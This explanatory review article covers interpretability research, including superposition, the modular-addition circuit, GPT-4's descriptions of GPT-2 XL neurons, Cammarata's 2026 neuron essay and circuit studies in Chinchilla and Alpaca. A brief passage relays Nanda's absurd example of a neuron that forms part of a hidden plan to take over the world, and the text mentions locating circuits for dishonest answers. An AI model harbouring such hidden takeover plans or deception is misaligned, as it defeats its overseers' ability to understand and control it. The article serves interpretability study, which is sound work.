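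The toy model proves that superposition can happen under ordinary training, and shows when it is useful. It can't prove that language models use superposition, because the researchers built numerous, rare and mostly independent features into the data. They pointed to consistent evidence from real networks, such as InceptionV1 having more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are presumably more specific and rarer. They expected superposition to carry over to real models, but were much less confident about the geometry, parts of which they thought might be "too elegant to be true".

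"Toy Models of Superposition" defines a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to representing. The paper describes this definition as slightly circular, and it is hard to apply outside the toy model. If the superposition hypothesis is right, researchers need to find the directions that represent features instead of reading neurons one by one. Sparse autoencoders are designed to find those directions.

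### Addition on a circle

Modular addition works like a clock, on which five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add on a clock with 113 hours. Only 12,769 questions are possible, and they trained it on 30% of them.

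The network soon answered all the training questions correctly but failed on the others. Only after about 10,000 passes through the training data did its accuracy on unseen questions climb to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. By then it must have contained some general method of adding, which Nanda and colleagues worked out from its parameters and activations:

1. The embedding turns each number into angles. For a frequency $k$, it represents the number $a$ by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$.
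2. The attention and MLP layers add the angles. With $\alpha$ for the first number's angle, $w_k a$, and $\beta$ for the second's, $w_k b$, they use the identities
$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$
3. For each possible answer $c$, the output matrices calculate $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct.
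4. The network adds up these values over several frequencies to get the logit of $c$.

The main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. For example, 60 + 70 is 130, or 17 on this clock. At frequency 14, the answer 17 scores 1, but 9 and 25 both score 0.998. At frequency 35, those two wrong answers score −0.99. When all five frequencies are added with equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and each of the two wrong answers scores about 1.4.

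The evidence for this algorithm is unusually good. The matrix that turns neuron activations into logits could contain any pattern, but ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, reproduce it with an error below 0.55% of its size. Along those directions, the predicted $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ explain 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations. The formula in step 3, with one fitted coefficient per frequency, explains 95% of the variance in all the logits for all possible questions.

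Interventions agreed with the measurements. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits sharply increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. Without the ten directions, the network did worse than random guessing. The researchers also approximated 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using a single frequency. Replacing the neurons' activations with the values from these formulas raised the loss by only 3% and did not change accuracy.

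This counted as an almost complete explanation because it runs from input to output, includes the MLP layer and covers every possible input. The name circuit in GPT-2 small leaves out the MLP layers and covers a few sentence templates. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still describes the algorithm for modular addition as fully reverse-engineered. That slightly overstates the result, since 79 neurons did not fit the formulas well, and the formulas describe the neurons' outputs without fully showing how ReLUs produce the multiplication in step 2.

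Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to study how the network learned. They kept only the five frequencies in the logits of earlier versions of the network and measured the loss, which started to fall long before accuracy on unseen questions rose. The general method therefore developed gradually alongside the memorised answers, although accuracy alone did not show this. Accuracy on unseen questions jumped when weight decay, a training rule that shrinks parameters, removed the memorised answers.

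Nanda and colleagues report that the analysis took considerable manual effort, and they thought larger models would require automated methods. The analysis also depended on the Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves. This tool makes the network look simple, but *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that it is specific to modular addition.

Earlier studies of networks trained on modular multiplication found a dense mixture of all frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* attributes this result to using the Fourier transform for addition. With the version for multiplication, the network's embedding becomes sparse, and the network turns out to use logarithms to convert multiplication into addition. This is encouraging in principle, because it shows that a network that looks messy can have a simple explanation nobody has found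 yet. But for most of what a language model does, nobody knows what the right tool for analyzing it would be.

Even a full explanation of one network may not apply to another trained on the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work in which different training settings led to different circuits for modular addition. It also describes a failed attempt to extend the modular addition algorithm to permutations. One group concluded that networks learned a generalised form of the algorithm, but another found a different mechanism in networks trained under identical conditions.

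### Word pairs and French text in Pythia

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (May 2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for superposition in real language models. They studied seven models from the Pythia family, released by the research group EleutherAI, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their method, sparse probing, trains a simple classifier to detect a feature from the activations of at most $k$ neurons. The number of neurons needed can suggest whether the feature has a neuron of its own or is spread across several.

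The researchers tested more than 100 features, including 21 compound terms such as "social security", which mean something different from their separate words. In the early layers, they found many neurons that responded to a compound but not to either of its words in other pairs. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. But when they added up the activations of three such neurons, the total separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed.

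Word pairs are an ideal case for superposition because only one pair can end at any given token. Two are never present at once, so the worst failure of the pentagon cannot occur. The parameters also fit the theory. An idealised model of superposition predicts large input weights combined with strongly negative biases, and this combination was concentrated in roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers.

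Looking only at a neuron's strongest activations would have missed much of this. For one neuron in the smallest model, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most strongly in a large body of text came from German words beginning with "Schönhe", but the neuron also responded to "prime factors" and many other phrases.

In the middle layers, by contrast, some neurons seemed to represent a single broad property of the text, such as whether it is in French. One was active on the word "return" only in code in the Go programming language. Setting a French neuron to zero in the 70-million-parameter model raised the loss on French text by 8% and barely affected other text. In the largest model, removing one such neuron raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%. Gurnee and colleagues warn that it is hard to prove a neuron has only one meaning, because the neuron might also respond to something too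 rare to appear in the sample.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

The compound-word result is good evidence that early layers spread features across shared neurons, but it is less clear whether it proves superposition. A single neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several features, which a researcher can see by checking what activates it. Superposition is a claim about a whole set of activations. It implies that some neurons are polysemantic, but neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons too.

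A layer might have fewer features than neurons and still represent them in directions that don't line up with the neurons, as in the rotated example from *The Tangled Web They Weave*. Researchers could then separate the features by rotating the axes back, which is impossible in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues partly addressed this possibility by comparing individual neurons with random combinations of neurons. The individual neurons detected compound words better, so they seem to be meaningful units.

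Neurons can also acquire several meanings by accident. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with enough room to give every feature its own direction. Random starting values can put several features on the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparsity can keep them there during training. Some of the evidence for superposition may also come from mislabelling, since *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* argues that standard measures overestimate superposition when a neuron responds to one word with two senses.

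To demonstrate superposition directly, researchers would have to identify more recoverable features than dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues had only about 100 features, while a typical layer has thousands of neurons. They argued instead that GPT-3 can probably recognise more people than it has neurons, which number roughly 5 million. The argument is plausible and makes some sharing of neurons likely, but it doesn't measure how the model represents those people. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They add that dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so its success would not prove that superposition occurs.

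Gurnee and colleagues expected their basic findings to apply to GPT-4 because they had seen the same patterns in models of very different sizes. But they acknowledged that their largest model was less than a tenth the size of the frontier models of the time and might lack whatever made those models so capable. They also improvised their checks for each feature, which took a lot of work, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model alone has about 524,000 neurons.

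## GPT-4 describes the neurons of GPT-2 XL

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), published by OpenAI in May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release, used GPT-4 to describe every neuron of GPT-2 XL and to test the descriptions. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, dates from 2019 and has 1.5 billion parameters. Its 48 MLP layers have 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in total, too many for people to inspect by hand.

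The idea came from Nick Cammarata, who had studied the neurons of InceptionV1 with Olah. In October 2026 he argued that the field, himself included, had misread those neurons, and that most neurons in language models are understandable.

### Describe, predict, compare

Leo Gao, one of the paper's authors, found a neuron in GPT-2 XL that responds to "don't stop". Suppose for simplicity that it is active on "stop" whenever the word follows "don't", and never otherwise. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarise the method, which would treat this neuron as follows:

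1. The researchers run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 short pieces of text and record the neuron's activation at every token. They show GPT-4 the pieces with the strongest activations, with the number written beside each token, and ask what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 might answer "the word 'stop'".
2. GPT-4 then receives this description and some text without the activations, and predicts the activation at each token. Here it would predict a high value wherever "stop" occurs.
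3. A program compares the predictions with the real activations. The score is their correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated.

For example, a neuron's real activation might be 10 at the first "stop" in "Don't stop now because the next bus stop is closed" and 0 at the other nine words, counting each word as one token. If GPT-4 predicts 10 at both uses of "stop" and 0 elsewhere, the score is 0.67. The square of the score is the share of the variance in the real activations that the predictions capture, here 44%. The more precise description "'stop' after 'don't'" would score 1.

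The two descriptions score differently only because the sentence mentions a bus stop. In text picked because it activates the neuron strongly, nearly every "stop" would follow "don't", so the vaguer description would also score close to 1. In random text, most neurons are active so rarely that a small sample may contain no activation at all. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored descriptions on a mixture of the two, but even a mixture contains few near misses like the bus stop. EleutherAI uses the example of "stop" after "don't" to explain why this kind of scoring favours overly broad descriptions, a tendency Gao had noticed during the original project.

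A correlation also can't show whether the part of the behaviour that a description misses matters to the model. For that, the researchers had a second score, based on ablation. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much GPT-2 XL's output changed:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{D(\text{predicted})}{D(\text{average})}$$

$D(\text{predicted})$ is the average difference, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, between the model's normal next-token probabilities and those it gives with the predicted activations. $D(\text{average})$ is the same quantity when the neuron is fixed at its average activation. A score of 1 means that the predictions substitute perfectly for the neuron, and 0 means that they are no better than a constant. This test takes far more computation than the correlation, so the researchers mostly relied on the correlation,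 which they found to be a reasonable stand-in.

They also considered whether GPT-4 might write descriptions that help GPT-4 predict activations but mean little to a person. People who compared descriptions preferred the higher-scoring ones, which suggests this was not a serious problem.

### Scores for 307,200 neurons

Most of the descriptions were poor. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reused the data, reports an average score of 0.15. A description with that score captures about 2% of the variance in its neuron's activations. About 5,200 neurons, or 1.7% of the total, had descriptions that scored above 0.71, the level needed to capture more than half of the variance. Just over 1,000 had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI conceded in its summary that most of these neurons are not very interesting. The researchers also found many interesting neurons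 that GPT-4 did not understand.

Scores fell from the early layers to the late ones. They also fell steeply when the researchers applied the method to larger models, possibly because those models have more late layers. More capable models wrote better descriptions, but the improvement was slow. OpenAI emphasised this improvement and expected explanations to get better as models did. That is reasonable, but GPT-4 was itself one of the large models that people wanted to understand, and the drop in scores with model size suggests its neurons would be much harder to describe than those of GPT-2 XL.

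OpenAI also paid contractors to write descriptions. Theirs scored higher than GPT-4's, but still low, so GPT-4's weakness as an explainer can't be the whole reason for the poor results. Some neurons may behave in ways too complicated for a short description, and the contractors' scores also depended on a model's imperfect predictions of activations. Larger models were better at predicting activations from a description, but none matched people.

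Bills and colleagues found several ways to raise the scores. GPT-4 could suggest counterexamples to its own description, see how the neuron responded to them, and revise the description. Training the explained model with a different activation function also helped. The largest gain came from describing directions in a layer's activations instead of single neurons. Gao wrote a procedure that starts from a random direction, has GPT-4 describe it, adjusts the direction to fit the description better, and repeats. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons.

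Superposition would predict this if the directions were the model's real features. But the procedure selects directions that are easy to describe, so a high score doesn't show that the model uses them. Researchers later applied the same scoring to features found by sparse autoencoders, which are trained on a different objective.

OpenAI listed further limits. The descriptions cover what activates a neuron but not what the neuron then does. A neuron that is active on full stops would get the same description whether it raised the probability of a capital letter next or helped to count sentences. Since the descriptions record only correlations, even a good one could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. The team also mistakenly calculated activations with a slightly different version of the activation function from the one GPT-2 uses, according to an August 2023 notice in OpenAI's code repository,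 which Ecosyste.ms reproduces. The median error for GPT-2 small was only 0.009, so the mistake probably made little difference to the overall results.

### Are the best descriptions true?

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). Their test helps show whether the 1,000 or so best descriptions are a useful start.

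They first read each description as a claim that the neuron is active on all texts that refer to a certain concept, and only on those. A description can fail because the neuron is inactive on some texts that fit, or because it is active on some that don't. "The word 'stop'" fails in the first way, since the simplified neuron above is inactive when "stop" refers to a bus stop. A researcher who tests the description on ordinary sentences containing "stop" will find the error immediately, even if the description scored well on the original text.

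They also read each description as a claim about cause and effect, which they tested by intervening on the neuron, as in activation patching.

Even the descriptions with the highest scores had high error rates on the first reading. On the second, the effects were close to a random baseline, except for neurons related to numbers. A score of 0.8 therefore gives little assurance that the description is accurate, or that the neuron does what the description suggests. Bills and colleagues had mostly measured correlation and claimed no more than that, but people who want to use such descriptions, for example to find the part of a model responsible for dishonest answers, need the stronger claims to be true.

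Natural language is part of the problem, because many of the best-scoring descriptions are so vague that two people could disagree about which texts they cover. Huang and colleagues consider restricting explanations to a more precise fragment of English, but readers would then need training to understand them. They suggest that a programming language might be better. They also question whether single neurons are the right thing to describe, a doubt much of the field shared by then.

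### Pointed shapes and "do it yourself"

Cammarata reopened that question in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay dated 15 October 2026 on the site of Goodfire, the interpretability company where he now works. He argues that neurons are the right units after all, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Cammarata starts with the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020, he and Olah had found no feature that the two share. He now thinks they share a pointed V shape. He says he had seen the images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might have in common.

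It is easy to think of an explanation after seeing the examples, so the neuron's responses to other images are more useful evidence. According to the *Hindustan Times*, in *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), it also responds to pool tables, but not to the face of a dobermann or to a snail's shell. IBTimes UK (2026), in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, adds that it responds to V-shaped flames and that rounded shapes lower its activation. A neuron that responded to two unrelated things, cats and cars, would not be expected to respond to flames. The V-shape interpretation therefore does more than relabel the original examples, although the category is loose enough that somebody could probably find a V in many photographs.

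Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred similar neurons, each of which detects one pose or arrangement across dogs, cars and other objects. He agrees that the network's last layer looked incoherent, but he blames its design and the poor tools of the time. He reports that after later improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If this is right, a shortage of neurons can't be the main reason for the original incoherence, because the improved network is no larger.

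He proposes that the remaining multiple meanings come from a process he calls "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one meaning, develops related ones, and then develops others from those. One neuron in a language model responds to "iy", then also to "diy", and from there to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only its responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

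Another neuron, in a frontier model, was active mostly on "pr" but also on apparently random strings in web addresses and on some Bengali. Cammarata expected an arbitrary mixture this time, but the strings were encoded text containing "pr" words, and he found the same connection when he translated the Bengali.

Researchers can study a neuron as it is when its multiple meanings come from recursive generalization, because those meanings belong together in the network's internal representation. Under superposition, a neuron's mixture of meanings carries almost no information, so researchers first have to separate the features.

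Cammarata's wider argument, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in his newsletter, thezvi, has four steps. He argues first that networks learn by generalising almost everywhere, so nothing prevents ordinary scientific study of their neurons. Second, with modern models and tools, this study goes better than most people expect. Third, it gets easier over time, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. Fourth, this approach might be most of what interpretability needs, though he labels this step highly speculative.

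His evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters. A neuron in this model can have strongly positive or negative activations, and he treats each sign, or "pole", as a separate unit. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models of up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. One of his examples is a neuron for the feeling of being proved right when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative.

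He also says that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. However, Bills and colleagues got much lower scores on larger models in 2023. Both observations could be correct, because GPT-4 tended to name a broad category where a specific one would have fitted better, and such descriptions will do worse as neurons become more specific. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, and the models also differ in their design.

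The evidence does not address every part of the case for superposition. It is hard to see a V shape in the Pythia neuron that responds to "Schönhe", "prime factors" and many other phrases. Perhaps they have something in common that nobody has looked long enough to find, but the hypothesis is difficult to refute because someone can always look longer. Cammarata writes that polysemanticity is often "more a claim about the observer than the neuron". Saying that a neuron has a single meaning can also be a claim about the observer, if the observer may make the description as abstract as necessary.

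### Why 1.7% and 70% measure different things

Cammarata also went back to GPT-2 XL. Using modern AI tools, he examined a random sample of 500 of its 307,200 neurons and judged that about 70% have just one main meaning. The sample is large enough that the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. News reports compared this result with the 1.7% from 2023, but the two figures measure different things, so the comparison doesn't show that researchers can now understand 40 times as many neurons.

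For 1.7% of neurons, GPT-4's description predicted more than half of the variance in activations. A neuron could fall below this threshold because it had several meanings, because GPT-4 misunderstood it, because the description was too broad, or because the predictions made from a good description were poor. A high score requires predicting how strongly the neuron activates on each token. A label such as "satisfaction at a good bargain" may be exactly right and still give little idea of which words in a paragraph will activate the neuron most.

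The 70% is the share of neurons that a researcher judged to have one main meaning, allowing for offshoots. This judgement doesn't require anyone to predict an activation. A neuron with one clear meaning and a bad description from 2023 counts towards the 70% but not the 1.7%.

A description can also score high when the neuron has more than one meaning. If a neuron is active only on Bengali and on chess notation, the description "Bengali or chess notation" could score close to 1.

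The 2023 figure is best understood as a measure of how well one automatic procedure worked, not as an estimate of how many neurons have a single meaning. Measuring progress fairly would require new descriptions of the same neurons, scored by the same method.

Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about people who compared the 1.7% with the 90% for Qwen3-32B. That comparison is worse because the two figures also come from different models and count different units. In the Qwen3-32B figure, a neuron that represents one thing when its activation is positive and something unrelated when it is negative counts as two clean poles.

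### "Not a significant update"

Mowshowitz quotes an anonymous OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, predicting that people may remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, was enthusiastic on the day, but in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, he wrote that Cammarata may well be wrong, or right about the neurons but wrong about what follows from them.

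Interpretability researchers were mostly less enthusiastic. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and was the first author of the modular addition study, found the results somewhat interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. His objection is hard to dismiss because both the 70% and the 90% depend on where someone draws the line between an offshoot and a second meaning. Cammarata counts "do it yourself" as part of the meaning of a neuron that began with "iy" because he can trace the path from one to the other, but a reader who only wants to know what the neuron's activation indicates in a given sentence might well disagree.

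Nanda's other worry would remain even if every neuron had one clear meaning. Researchers may understand some of what a neuron does, but it will be hard to guarantee that they have the complete picture. In his deliberately absurd example, as reported by the *Hindustan Times*, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a representation of socks. A network's behavior depends on combinations of neurons, which vastly outnumber the neurons themselves, and a dictionary of single neurons does not contain them. Cammarata would presumably reply with his crossword argument, that each explained neuron makes the rest easier to work out. That might well speed up the research, but guaranteeing that nothing is missing requires much more.

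Gao, who helped write the 2023 paper, was also unexcited. A post that Mowshowitz quotes lists him among the interpretability researchers who considered the essay "fine", while people outside the field treated it as a revelation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, answered with a parable and did not accept the essay's conclusions. Mowshowitz thinks Yudkowsky became only slightly less pessimistic. Mowshowitz takes a middle view, considering the essay good and important work, assuming it holds up, but seeing no sign in it that anyone is about to solve interpretability.

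### The companion paper and a second team

Several sceptics wanted to wait for the technical paper promised in the essay. Goodfire published it on 10 November 2026. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. Cammarata is a co-author.

The paper focuses on what a neuron computes rather than what activates it. It groups the small circuits around each neuron into "modes", so a neuron can have one mode, mostly one, or several. One example is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. AI agents write the descriptions, and four tests evaluate them. One is simulation, the kind of test Bills and colleagues introduced. Another, input synthesis, checks whether a description can be used to write new text that activates the neuron. These tests are a better response to Nanda's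 first objection than any number of examples, because a description that is too loose should fail them.

The researchers also compare neurons with random directions in the same space. This matters because people are good at finding themes in any collection of texts. If random directions seemed just as meaningful, a neuron's apparent meaning would reveal little about the network.

Less than two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, reported related results in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They too looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", though it looks like a textbook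 polysemantic neuron if one considers only what activates it. An automatic description of what activates the neuron did not mention the name, which is the weakness that OpenAI had illustrated with full stops.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is encouraging for interpreting a neuron's contribution on a particular occasion. It is weaker evidence against superposition, because a neuron could still serve unrelated purposes on different occasions. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features shared dimensions because they were rarely present together.

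*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* also tested whether single neurons are useful in practice. It selected neurons in open models by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, they worked about as well as methods that require training.

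## Circuit analysis on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters

The neuron descriptions of 2023 covered every neuron in one model, but none in much depth. Two other studies each tried to explain a single behaviour in a much larger model. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with more than 500 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions.

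### Choosing an answer and naming its letter

Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of roughly 16,000 questions on subjects from high school biology to professional accounting. One question is when Marx thought religion would disappear. The prompt lists four options labelled (A) to (D) and ends with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter.

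To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to identify the right option and then find its letter, and it can do the first without the second. The 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla was right 68% of the time when judged by the letter it gave. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% by letter, barely better than guessing, and 32% when judged by the text of the answer. The smaller version seems to have been able to identify some right answers but not match them to their letters.

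The researchers checked this with questions that require no knowledge, such as which of four options is the word fragment "concent". Only the largest model beat chance. The smaller ones limited their answers to A, B, C and D but chose among the four at random.

The study covers only how Chinchilla gets from the correct option to its letter, on six subjects where the model does particularly well. It leaves to later work how the model retrieves the knowledge it needs to answer, such as what it has learned about Marx.

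### 45 parts out of 5,200

Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and an MLP layer, which makes 5,200 parts. Lieberum and colleagues first measured how much each part contributes directly to the logits of the four letters. They subtracted the average over the four, because a part that raises all of them equally doesn't help to choose between them. For example, if a head adds 3 to the logit of C and 1 to each of the others, its net contribution to C is 1.5.

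Across 128 prompts, 32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of all the positive contributions to the correct letter. The researchers then ran the model on one question while replacing these 45 components' activations with those from another question. The model mostly gave the letter that was correct for the other question.

This is good evidence that the choice of letter passes through these 45 parts. It doesn't show that these parts alone are enough to answer a question, because their activations came from a normal run in which the rest of the model had already processed the question and computed the answer. Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of patching finds a cross-section of the circuit. The test of the name circuit in GPT-2 small was stricter in this respect, since it removed the information from every head outside the circuit.

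The 32 heads fall roughly into four groups, though the boundaries are not sharp:

- Correct letter heads attend from the final token to the label of the right option, and raise the logit of that letter.
- Single letter heads mostly attend to one particular letter, whichever option is right.
- Uniform heads attend about equally to all four letters.
- Amplification heads attend to the last few tokens, and may strengthen information that is already there.

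Most of the 13 MLP layers were also specialised. They contributed strongly when one or two particular letters were correct, and otherwise had little effect or even did some harm. So a general ability to answer multiple-choice questions seems to come partly from components that help only with particular letters.

The correct letter heads are the most interesting because they could perform the whole final step for any letter. Working backwards from them, the researchers found another group, which they called content gatherers. If the right option is C, these heads attend from the final token to the end of C's text and bring information about that text to the final token. The correct letter heads use this information to attend to the label "C". A diffuse set of MLP layers has already strengthened the information at that label about which letter it is, and the correct letter heads copy this to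 the output. The researchers had only preliminary evidence for the earlier parts of this account and did not verify every connection.

The researchers could not satisfactorily explain two of their results. The two heads or MLP layers with the largest direct contributions had a much smaller effect when the researchers patched them individually and let the rest of the model respond. On questions where B was the right answer, patching almost any of the 45 parts made the right letter less likely. The researchers suspected that other parts were compensating, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small.

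### Three dimensions, and what they represent

Lieberum and colleagues also studied how the heads that attend to the right letter identify it. In each head, the query at the final token and the key at each label are vectors of 128 numbers. The researchers collected these vectors from 1,024 prompts, subtracted the averages, and looked for the few directions in which the vectors varied most. Three directions captured roughly 65% to 80% of the variation. When the researchers kept only those three, the heads worked as well as before on ordinary MMLU questions.

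In one of the most important heads, the keys for A, B, C and D form four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron. The queries point towards the matching corners but are more spread out, perhaps because the model's answer is sometimes uncertain.

The compression is impressive, but keeping any four labels equally far apart takes three dimensions. Researchers can infer from it that the heads distinguish four things, but not which features they use to do so. A direction could represent "second item in the list" or "the letter B", and in ordinary questions the second item is always labelled B.

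The researchers guessed that the directions represented an item's place in the list, and changed the prompts to test this. Replacing the line breaks between options with full stops or semicolons made no significant difference, and neither did removing the introductory sentence. Then they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P. If the three directions represented only the place in the list, they should have worked as well as before, but they recovered only a third to a half of the loss.

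Position in the list therefore explains part of what these heads do, and the particular letters seem to explain another part. The queries and keys for random letters still pointed in roughly the same directions as before, but less strongly. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did poorly and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing, so that test provides little evidence about the three directions.

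In the discussion below Nanda's informal summary of *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, a member of the team suggested a reason for the untidy result. If the second option in the training data is always labelled B, training does not reward a model for separating "second option" from "option B", so the model may use both.

Lieberum and colleagues also tried to write the heads' operation as a short computer program. It finds the number of the right item, looks up the label with that number, and raises the logit of that label. The program is easy to follow, but they called the names in it correct only "to a first approximation". Unlike the program, the heads work better with some labels than with others. They doubted that anyone could use the program to predict what the heads would do with a list labelled 1, 2, C, D.

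### Later work on the same task

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) studied the same kind of task in openly available models and also found that attention heads were mainly responsible for producing the letter. When the labels were Q, Z, R and X, two of the models sometimes favoured A, B, C or D in the middle layers and switched to the labels in the prompt only near the end. Nobody has shown that Chinchilla does this, but the result illustrates how a model can handle unusual labels by adding a step that an analysis of ordinary questions would miss.

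The smaller of those two models was the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. Lieberum and colleagues had suspected that their 7-billion-parameter model failed because multiple-choice questions were rare in its training data, not because the task was inherently hard. The later result supports that explanation. It also means Chinchilla's size was probably not essential to the behaviour they explained.

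The Chinchilla study concentrated on the final token, where the model outputs the letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) looked earlier in the prompt, using models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers on the residual stream and could tell which option the model favoured as soon as it had read the last option. When they shuffled the labels, the classifiers at that point still identified the position of the right option but not its letter, which became readable only close to the answer.

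This fits a process in which the model first selects an option and then finds its label, but the causal evidence is weaker. Patching the directions that the classifiers used had a negligible effect at the end of the options and a large effect only at the final token. The information is present early, but the experiment did not show that the model uses it in that form.

### Testing a proposed algorithm in Alpaca

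Lieberum and colleagues started from the model's parts and asked what they did. Wu and colleagues instead wrote down algorithms that would solve a task, then searched the model's activations for the algorithms' variables. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where".

Alpaca had to answer yes if an item's price fell within a given range, such as 2.50 to 7.50 dollars, and no otherwise. The prompt gave the range first and then the price. Alpaca was right 85% of the time when the two ends of the range were between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars apart.

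A model could tell whether a price falls within a range in several ways. It could check that the price is above the lower limit and below the upper limit, or it could find the midpoint of the range and check that the price is close enough to it. Both methods always give the right answer, so nobody could tell from correct answers alone which one a model uses.

The researchers distinguished them by copying a variable from one input into another. Suppose the first input has the range 2.50 to 7.50 and the price 1.50, and the second has the range 3.50 to 8.50 and the price 9.50. The right answer to both is no, but only the second price is above its lower limit. If Alpaca stores whether the price is above the lower limit, copying that value from the second input into the first should make the model treat 1.50 as above the lower limit. Since 1.50 is also below the upper limit, the answer should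 change to yes.

To do this, one has to know where the model stores the variable. Wu and colleagues picked a layer and a token, where the residual stream is a vector of 4,096 numbers, and assumed that the variable might be spread across all of them. They therefore looked for a rotation of the space that would gather it into a block of coordinates. With $h_1$ for the vector from the first input and $h_2$ for the one from the second, the swap produces

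$$h' = R^{-1}\big((1-m)\circ R h_1 + m\circ R h_2\big)$$

Here $R$ is the rotation and $R^{-1}$ undoes it. The list $m$ contains a 1 for each coordinate to take from the second input and a 0 for each one to keep, and $\circ$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The model then continues from $h'$ as normal.

At first the rotation is wrong and the swap does nothing useful. Training on 20,000 examples adjusts $R$ and the size of the block until the model's answers after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible. Alpaca's own parameters stay fixed. The method extends one from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which found perfect matches in small networks but required researchers to try different block sizes by hand.

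The score is the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms:

| Variable that the swap should transfer | Best score | Score with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| That check and the check against the upper limit, as two variables | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
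| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The range as a whole | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

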